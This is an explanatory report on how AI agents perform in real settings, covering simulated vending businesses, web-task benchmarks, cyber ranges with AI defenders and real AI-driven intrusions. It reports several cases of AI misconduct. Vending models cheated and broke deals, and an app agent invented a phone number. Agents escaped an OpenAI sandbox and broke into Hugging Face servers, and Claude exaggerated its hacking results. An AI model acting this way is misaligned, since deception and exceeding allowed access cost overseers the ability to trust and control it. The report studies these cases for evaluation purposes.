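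Anthropic then gave the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried to get free goods from it. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Simulated businesses have meanwhile made steadily more money. The table's figures for them come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

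| Business | Model in charge | Customers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated year, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated | Ended with $8,017 |
| Simulated year against rival machines, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Simulated | Ended with $11,182 |
| Anthropic's office, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Staff, some of them seeking discounts and free goods | Net worth fell |
| Anthropic's offices, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Staff who had mostly tired of asking for discounts | Few loss-making weeks |
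| Newspaper office, 2025 | Claude | Reporters trying to get free goods | Started with $1,000 and was ruined |

The models with the highest simulated balances are newer than the ones that ran the real shops, so the difference in results can't be due to the setting alone. The newsroom is more informative because Anthropic gave the reporters the same set-ups it had used in its own office, where the later one had become mostly profitable. Good results with ordinary customers, even real ones, therefore didn't protect the business from people determined to exploit it.

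The office shop lost money because the model was too generous, while the simulated businesses made money partly by cheating. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Cheating would probably cost a real shop more, since customers can dispute charges and price-fixing is often illegal. The models in the simulations also identified their setting as simulated, which may have affected their behavior.

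So Vending-Bench is reasonable evidence that a model can keep track of stock and money for a long time. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when customers learn how to manipulate the model, or about whether anyone would want to buy from it again.

### Websites that block robots

Many websites watch for automated visitors and block them, a mild form of active defence, but a copy of a website on a researcher's computer usually lets every visitor in. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on 144 live sites, with 153 everyday tasks such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job.

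An agent that succeeded in a test on a live site would leave a business with a false order. To prevent this, the researchers had a person complete each task first and noted which message to the site's server made the action final. When an agent sent that message, their software recorded and blocked it. Another model then compared the agent's work with the person's.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the most of the eight models, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. Zhang and colleagues report that these scores are far below the agents' results on established tests in controlled environments. But those tests contain different tasks, many of which don't require filling in long forms, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from using live sites. Running the same tasks on copies of the same sites would separate the two causes.

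The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually didn't fail for lack of effort. It typically took 64 actions when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, and many failed runs consisted of repeated attempts to get past the same obstacle. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 actions and often quit early. Six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation step and then stopped. ClawBench counts this as a failure because the user had asked for the whole task, though a real customer might be happy to press the final button, or even prefer to.

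In other respects ClawBench was easier than ordinary use. The researchers left out sites that require a code sent by phone or a check of identity documents. Because the final message never reached the site, it also couldn't be rejected for a declined card or a table that was already taken.

The agent also has to fill in that last message correctly. TIGER-Lab's public leaderboard, *ClawBench*, covers a newer set of 130 tasks. One model on it sent the right kind of final message in 48% of tasks but filled it in correctly in only 18%. A test that only checked whether the agent reached the end would count an order to the wrong address as a success.

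### An agent that published an app

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Benchmarks can overstate it because developers can train on any task precise enough for a computer to grade, and because test questions leak into training data. They can understate it because an agent that may be able to do the rest of the job can fail over something incidental, such as a robot check, a blocked page or a limit on how often it can contact a site, with nobody there to help.

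Budgets and time limits also hold scores down. Researchers can't spend $1,000 on each task in a benchmark of hundreds, but a company might spend that much on one valuable job. ClawBench stopped each run after 30 minutes, and one of its models, GLM-5, hit that limit on 69 of the 153 tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues propose giving an agent one long, real task, helping it past incidental obstacles and closely reading the records of its work. In the first experiment of their CRUX project, they asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms.

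The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four were because of a software crash or steps that Apple reserves for humans. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent already had the login details it couldn't find. The agent would have failed a benchmark that allowed no help, even though it could do nearly all the work.

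The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

The records also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. The app also had faults, including a sound switch that did nothing. Apple's approval was therefore weak evidence that the app was good or that the agent had filled in the forms honestly.

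One run can't show how often the agent would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. It also can't show whether another model would have done better. The researchers had rehearsed the task twice, stopping before submission, and had spent about eight hours preparing accounts and software, so a user who only typed the request might have been less likely to succeed.

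Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because agents could soon submit apps in large numbers. If Apple responds with stricter checks, later agents will face a harder review than this one did, and how they handle rejection may matter more.

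## Do AI systems that break into undefended networks also break into defended ones?

The best-known evidence that AI systems can break into company networks comes from tests with no security team trying to stop them. Researchers have recently started adding defenders, and the results vary a great deal depending on the network and how effective the defender is.

### How a cyber range works

To build a cyber range, testers connect simulated computers as a company would and add user accounts and business software. They give the AI model its own computer, ordinary security tools and a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. The model then runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, often for hours.

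In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains why the AI Security Institute began building its own ranges. The institute had been adapting public capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden string, or "flag". These tasks were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and they poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker would face.

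Testers can score a range by whether the attacker reached the final goal, how many steps it completed, or how many computers or flags it captured. The choice affects how far apart two models look. The AI Security Institute divided The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview finished in three of ten runs in April, into 32 steps that it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, somewhat more than the 16 completed by the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, which finished none of its runs. Mythos Preview's three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18.

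Scores also depend on when the testers stop a run. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, but because it got stuck in the office part of the network, AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and The Last Ones in six of ten.

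### Zero Energy: stronger protection, but no security team

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as it had in The Last Ones. The computers ran endpoint protection, software that automatically blocks suspicious activity.

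AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its typical run took about three times as long. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

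With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 74% (at 95% confidence), and that estimate applies only to this network under these conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives most of the conditions that AISI attached to the result. Some made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company, and others probably made it harder.

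| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Easier than for members of the public using the released models |
| No person or AI responded to alerts | Easier |
| Some built-in Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation | Easier |
| The software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully updated network |
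| A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems | Easier than starting from outside |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems, real users or old, neglected equipment | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
| Nobody guided the models, and their budgets were limited | Harder |

AISI meant the models to start outside the protected network, but Thesis9 reports that the configuration error effectively let them begin as if they had already broken in. They still had no login details. The runs are therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a small, carefully built network once they are inside it, but they don't show how often the models would get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

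Whether the safeguards matter depends on whose behaviour the test is meant to predict. OpenAI added tighter safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the model should be more likely to refuse an ordinary customer who asks it to attack a company. The safeguards might not hinder someone who stole the model or found a way round them.

The models also had a narrow goal. They had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but they didn't have to stay hidden or do any damage. Endpoint protection could block some actions, which made the network a little less passive than The Last Ones. But nobody investigated its alerts, changed passwords or disconnected computers that behaved oddly. Even a small chance of detection at each step can stop most long attacks, and measuring that chance requires a defender on the range.

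### The same attacker, with and without a defender

Zero Energy and The Last Ones differ in too many ways for us to learn what a defender would change by comparing them. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating a defender's effect in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack several networks alone, then repeated some of the attacks with a second AI agent defending. The defender could tighten security settings, watch for intrusions and respond to them during the attack.

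Without a defender, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from eight networks on an open research platform, where the attacker captured 67 of 164 flags in one-hour sessions. The researchers then tried three ways of placing defenders on two of these networks: one agent on a single computer at a likely chokepoint, a separate agent on every computer, or one agent with central control of the whole network.

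| Defence | Flags lost on the 6-computer network | Flags lost on the 30-computer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the computer chosen |
| One agent on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with central control | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single defending agent at a chokepoint achieved little because the attacker could use a similar, unguarded computer instead. The larger network had ten web servers with the same weakness, so protecting one left nine exposed. In another placement, the agent guarded a computer that the attacker never reached. The worst result was 21 lost flags, one more than with no defender, so differences of a flag or two are probably due to chance.

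The two more extensive defences stopped the attacker completely, and one agent with central control cost as little as $1.31 a session. But on the 30-computer network, the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. The researchers scored the flags captured and didn't deduct points for cutting off the company's own customers and staff. A business that takes orders through its website couldn't protect itself this way for long. The fall from 20 flags to zero therefore exaggerates what a defender could do while keeping the company running.

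### Two professional training ranges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more complex ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to armed forces, governments and businesses. One simulates a technology company with about 20 computers. The other, a military exercise with about 15 computers, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker had to discover each network's layout, while the defender received a full map, administrative passwords and a 30-minute head start. Real security teams also know their networks better than an intruder does, but few get half an hour to prepare just before an attack.

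Besides Opus 4.6, the researchers tried a smaller defender, alias2-mini, which their company, Alias Robotics, designed to run on a customer's own computers.

| Network | Defender | Computers taken over | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 6 of 13 found | 5 h 4 min |
| Company | None, second session | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
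| Military | None | 16, including some outside the original 15 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to come from the company network, where the attacker took over 6 computers when Opus 4.6 was defending, compared with 11 in the better undefended session. The range leaves out the chokepoint defences, against which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags. It also leaves out alias2-mini's defence of the company network, where the attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as in the better undefended session.

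The comparison with 11 computers also overstates how much Opus 4.6 limited the attack. In the other undefended session, the attacker took over only six computers, the same number as against Opus 4.6, partly because some of the simulated computers crashed. The longer time is better evidence that the defender made a difference, but the attacker had gained control of the network's user accounts after about four and a half hours, so the 12-hour total overstates the practical delay.

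The difference in time matters even more on the military network. When the network was undefended, the attacker needed about 48 hours to take over all 16 computers, while both defended runs ended in under seven hours. The attacker took over only three computers in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours. For a short session, a fairer comparison may therefore be three computers against none, rather than 16.

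Opus 4.6 does seem to have stopped the attack. It detected the intruder after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get back in. But the attacker also failed completely against alias2-mini, which did almost nothing useful. It put its new firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because of existing protections, such as strong passwords, so this run was close to an undefended one. With only one defended run for each defender, nobody can say how much of the drop to zero came from the defence and how much from luck or the shorter time.

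The company network had fewer protections of its own, so mistakes by the defender mattered more. alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 in about two hours, so alias2-mini would rank first on a test that scored only detection speed. But it changed no passwords, sent most of its 66 helper agents to the wrong places, and locked itself out after four hours. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but failed to secure the monitoring system, which the attacker then used against it. The researchers had written the defenders' instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them for alias2-mini, so a better set-up might have narrowed the gap.

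The attacker also set off thousands of alerts, even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter opponent.

A live defender also creates new ways for a test to go wrong. In one run, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords. Had the researchers missed this, they might have credited the attacker with beating the defence. When blocked, attackers also attacked the system hosting the range. The researchers moved the two sides to separate machines and told the attacker which systems were out of bounds.

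### Twenty more runs on the same two networks

Some of the same researchers repeated the contest with more runs. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told Opus 4.6 to imitate each of five known hacking groups, and ran each version once against each defender on both networks. The attacker broke into the company network in all ten runs, taking over 2 to 12 computers. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

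If the runs are independent, ten successes in ten imply a true success rate of at least about 69%, and none in ten implies a rate of at most about 31%. So the difference between these two networks is very unlikely to be chance. The cause is much less clear, because the networks differ in size, layout and existing security, and the twenty runs cover only two networks. Results at a third company with slightly better passwords might resemble those from either one.

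The follow-up also had no undefended runs, so it can't show how much the defenders contributed. Each session lasted about six hours, including the defender's head start, on a military network that had earlier held out for about 48 hours against an unopposed attacker. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions wouldn't have changed the outcome, because attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating themselves. That is plausible, but the unopposed attacker had made its decisive progress there only after long, unproductive sessions, so six more hours would have been worth trying.

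The new runs make the earlier contrast between the two defenders less convincing. In single runs, alias2-mini had lost 11 company computers and Opus 4.6 only six, but in the follow-up both lost the company network every time. The attacker also targeted defensive software, taking control of the defender's own management system in eight of the ten break-ins. Installing more security tools may therefore give an intruder more to exploit if nobody secures those tools.

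The researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Both papers have authors from Alias Robotics, which sells AI defenders, and from CYBER RANGES, which sells the exercises. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* advertises the 0–55% result without mentioning the runs that fall outside that range. To their credit, the researchers published the details that undermine their headline claim, including alias2-mini's failure. But the follow-up describes the earlier finding as a reduction *by* 0–55%, when the original claim was a reduction *to* 0–55%. A fall from 100% to 10%, for example, fits the original claim but not the follow-up's version of it.

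### Do attackers and defenders improve together?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because the same improvements help defenders as well as attackers. An undefended range has no defender to improve, so it becomes easier as attackers get better.

Attack-and-defence contests, in which each side protects its own computers while trying to break into its opponent's, give some support to this. The US defence research agency DARPA held an early one for automated systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs repaired their own software and attacked each other's. In a more recent contest between language-model agents, Balassone and other researchers found no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders. This doesn't show that the two sides were equal, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.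 The company that ran the contest platform has since closed it, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment there.

Outside a contest, defenders may have less freedom than attackers to use the same model. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defending agents could change settings across a whole network without asking anyone. A hospital would have good reason to require approval first, since a mistaken change might cut doctors off from patients' records. Attackers don't have that worry, so defenders could fall further behind even if both sides get the same improved model.

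### Results that expire within months

Tests of hacking ability go out of date quickly, as the RAND Corporation found. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag tasks with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder tasks, even among participants with technical backgrounds, and AI help made no statistically significant difference.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their simple instructions required no real knowledge of security, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

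The retest used newer models, which did the work themselves instead of advising a person. It can't separate the effects of these two changes, but either way, the first study was no longer a guide to what a novice with current tools could do. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on changes that a different model had left on a target. They see this as a possible danger in real attacks. It is also a reason to reset the target between runs, because otherwise the second model looks faster and cheaper than it is.

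Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tasks may soon be too easy to distinguish between models and that future tests should include active defenders. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure any help that AI gives defenders.

Results from defended tests can also become outdated as newer models are released. The attacker in both defended experiments was Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones in AISI's April test. The Astra models now solve a much harder range every time, but AISI tested them without a security team defending the range. The failure of Opus 4.6 on the military network is therefore weak evidence about how the newer models would do there.

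### Does a defended test measure the attacker or the defender?

Sperisen and colleagues concede that tests with active defenders cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence makes a failed attack hard to interpret, since the attacker may be weak or the defender unusually good. Human defenders also get tired, and they learn from earlier rounds, so the tenth attacker may face a harder test than the first.

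A test without a defender still measures the attacker against one particular level of defence, which is zero. This makes the test easier to repeat, but the result is less relevant to any company that has a security team.

A formula much like the one behind chess ratings shows what testers can learn when both sides matter. If *a* is the attacker's skill and *d* is the defender's, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

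An attacker that succeeds half the time is as skilled as its defender, but both could be strong or both weak. Testers can still compare two attackers by giving them the same defender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attacker succeeds 73% of the time and another 27%. Against a defender two points stronger, their rates would fall to 27% and 5%. Both rates depend heavily on the defender, but the first attacker stays ahead.

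The formula assumes that one number can describe each side's skill everywhere, but the experiments with alias2-mini give some reason to doubt this. alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 on the 6-computer, 30-computer and military networks, but did much worse in its first defence of the company network. Testing against a single defender on a single network is therefore a poor way even to rank attackers. Separate results for several defenders would be more useful, because a company could look for the defender most like its own team.

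An AI attacker that beats a competent defender has shown more skill than one that takes over an undefended network. But an attacker that loses to a competent defender may still be dangerous to companies where nobody reads the alerts at weekends, so its failure is weaker evidence of safety than a failure on the same network with no defender.

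## What have AI attacks and security tests on real systems shown?

AI agents have also broken into systems that people use for work, sometimes with the owner's permission and sometimes without. These cases are closer to real-world conditions than a cyber range, but some owners helped more than others. A university that invites an agent in and tells its staff to let it work is still partly a cooperative target, unlike a company that finds an unknown intruder on its servers.

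### A university network whose staff knew about the test

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten security professionals look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They scored each finding on technical difficulty and seriousness. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, uses a team of language models that work in parallel and check findings before submitting them. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

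The version of ARTEMIS that came second submitted 11 findings, of which nine were real, and cost $59 an hour. The other version cost $18 an hour and also submitted 11 findings, but only six were real. A professional cost about $60 an hour, and eight of the ten professionals raised no false alarms. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

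The university had real defences, including intrusion detection on its more sensitive machines. But the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The result is good evidence that ARTEMIS can find serious flaws in a large working network, but weak evidence of how often it could exploit them without being stopped. The comparison with the professionals is fairer because they worked under the same arrangement, though it could still favour ARTEMIS, which ran up to eight helper agents at once and may have needed more approvals.

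The study also tested whether capture-the-flag scores predict the ranking of agents on a live network:

| Agent | Model | Capture-the-flag tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

Using the same model, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent scored almost equally on the puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high on the network. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours that counted. That persistence doesn't raise scores on short puzzles. Each agent had only one scored run on the network, so the small gap between the two CyAgent results may be chance.

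ARTEMIS also missed four flaws that it found once Lin and colleagues gave it hints. One was a serious flaw in a machine with a graphical interface, which eight of the ten professionals had found. ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly. However, it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't open its login page.

### Owners who search their own systems

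In 2026 the British government ran a pilot in which nine organisations used AI models to search their own published code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that participants made 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. In one team, a person checked every line of the AI's results, confirmed that the system was exposed and dealt with the false alarms. Staff then had to decide which flaws to fix first and repair them.

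Some of the 407 findings were flaws that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre doesn't say how many, so nobody can calculate how many of the findings were useful. It found no evidence that attackers had exploited any of them. The pilot is evidence that AI can find serious flaws in government code, including ones that would let an outsider run commands, but it doesn't show how often an AI attacker would turn such a flaw into a break-in.

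In a smaller exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff directed several models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. Models that only read the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but an experienced engineer judged that many were less serious than their labels or impossible to exploit.

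The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The chance of detection at each step can therefore vary greatly between two products on the same network, which matters a lot in a long attack. The exercise did not test whether staff would have acted on the alarms in time.

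### Planted flaws and genuine ones

Testers can calculate a success rate for flaws they plant in a program, because they know how many there are, but for genuine flaws they can only count discoveries. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge included both kinds. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in open-source software without human help.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later put that number at 25, of which the systems had repaired 12. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the 54 million lines of code contained, so 25 could be most of them or very few.

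The 77% probably wouldn't carry over to genuine flaws. The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on past ones, and a few were back doors with a telltale label that a system could simply delete. Many of the programs already underwent continuous automated testing, which had probably removed the easiest genuine flaws.

The contest results also understated what the systems could do. Zhang and colleagues tried standard techniques on the 63 scored flaws under laboratory conditions. One old technique, which feeds a program many varied inputs until it misbehaves, found 34 of them. Several finalists missed some of these flaws, often because their systems crashed, ran out of disk space or couldn't handle an unusual set-up. A system that applied the standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The final ranking was therefore a poor guide to technical skill, although reliability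 also matters if a system is to run unattended.

Automatic grading caused the opposite error by overstating how many flaws the agents had repaired. Zhang and colleagues had two general-purpose agents repair the flaws, and many repairs passed every automatic check. Experts then rejected 38% of one agent's passing repairs and 46% of the other's, in some cases because the repair hid a crash without removing its cause.

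After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to search important software that nobody had prepared for them. They had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. So success with planted flaws did predict that these systems could find real ones, but again we have only a count, with no success rate.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test does give a rate on real products, because it counts objectives instead of flaws. Each of its 226 challenges asks a model to achieve something specific against current software or hardware, with no planted flaw. The company also gave the models well-defined tasks of the older kind:

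| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in set tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| FrontierCyber: real products, no planted flaw | 15% | 38% |

Scores on simulated network attacks rose by only six points, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum, while the success rate on real products more than doubled. But evading detection, the skill that matters most against an active defender, barely improved. The trend in breaking into unmonitored products is therefore a poor guide to the trend in break-ins at companies that monitor their networks.

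Irregular had also graded the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" challenges, 15% of the "medium" and 17% of the "hard", so those three grades were almost useless for predicting where it would succeed. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "elite", and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines its "Critical" level partly as the ability to produce working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. In August 2026, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. Irregular's failures are some evidence that it hadn't, but they aren't conclusive.

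### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the breach was. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Cathedral said its agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders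 for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

According to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. If so, the defenders were active but didn't prevent the agents from reaching data. The case shows that AI agents can get into a company's business systems even when those systems are monitored. The 12 hours is not an estimate of how long it would take to get into another company's systems, because Cathedral chose both the target and what to announce, and a startup that sells security has little reason to publicise companies its agents failed to enter.

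### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a staged test of hacking ability, with the models' cyber safeguards off. The agents escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and looked for material that would help them solve the test.

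Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrative control in several parts of the company's infrastructure in under 13 hours. Hugging Face had active defenders, and an AI-assisted system detected the intrusion. The company removed the intruder and found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

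Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. That suggests it could have responded faster, and that a defender's strength may depend on when an attack starts, which a range with a fixed level of defence wouldn't measure.

An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved none of its runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, also took part. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced an attack the research model had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server. The agents had internet access, passwords that other people had left exposed, and a shared message board, none of which AISI's test offered. A model's failure on a hard range is therefore weak evidence that it can't contribute to a real break-in, especially alongside a stronger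 model.

The agents' aims also differed from a criminal's. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done more harm with the same access, while one who wanted to stay hidden might have acted more quietly.

### Espionage and crime

The first widely known campaign by hostile users came to light in November 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies.

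Claude often exaggerated its results during the campaign, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims. ARTEMIS had a similar fault on the university network. Testers who measure false claims may learn something useful about real attacks, although attackers, like defenders, can have someone check the results.

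The campaign is strong evidence that AI agents can do most of the work of breaking into well-resourced organisations. The figure of "a handful out of 30" is only weak evidence of how often they succeed, because the attackers picked the 30 targets, Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could confirm, and it banned the accounts while the campaign was under way.

Later cases involve attackers who adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took mail records from at least eight. When security products detected the operator's malicious software, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A test against a fixed version of a security product would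 not show whether AI could keep evading detection after the product was updated.

The same publication describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic names successful attacks on an education company, a retailer and a government agency in Southeast Asia. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Such cases show that small groups can now run campaigns that once needed many skilled people, but Anthropic selected them because they were its most notable cases, not because they were typical. Its investigators also found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The evidence from real attacks therefore mostly covers weaker models than those that score best on cyber ranges.

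### Why incident reports don't give a success rate

A success rate needs a count of all attempts, including failures, and incident reports don't supply one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attacks and 50 succeed, a true rate of 5%. The rate in public reports depends on which attacks people notice and disclose:

| | All attacks | Reports if 40% of successes and 2% of failures become public | Reports if 2% of successes and 40% of failures become public |
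|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Failed | 950 | 19 | 380 |
| Apparent success rate | 5% | 51% | 0.3% |

The middle column resembles news coverage, which includes data thefts but not blocked login attempts. The last column could describe a security company that logs every attack it blocks but misses stealthy intruders. Collecting more reports doesn't correct either error, because the new ones are selected in the same way.

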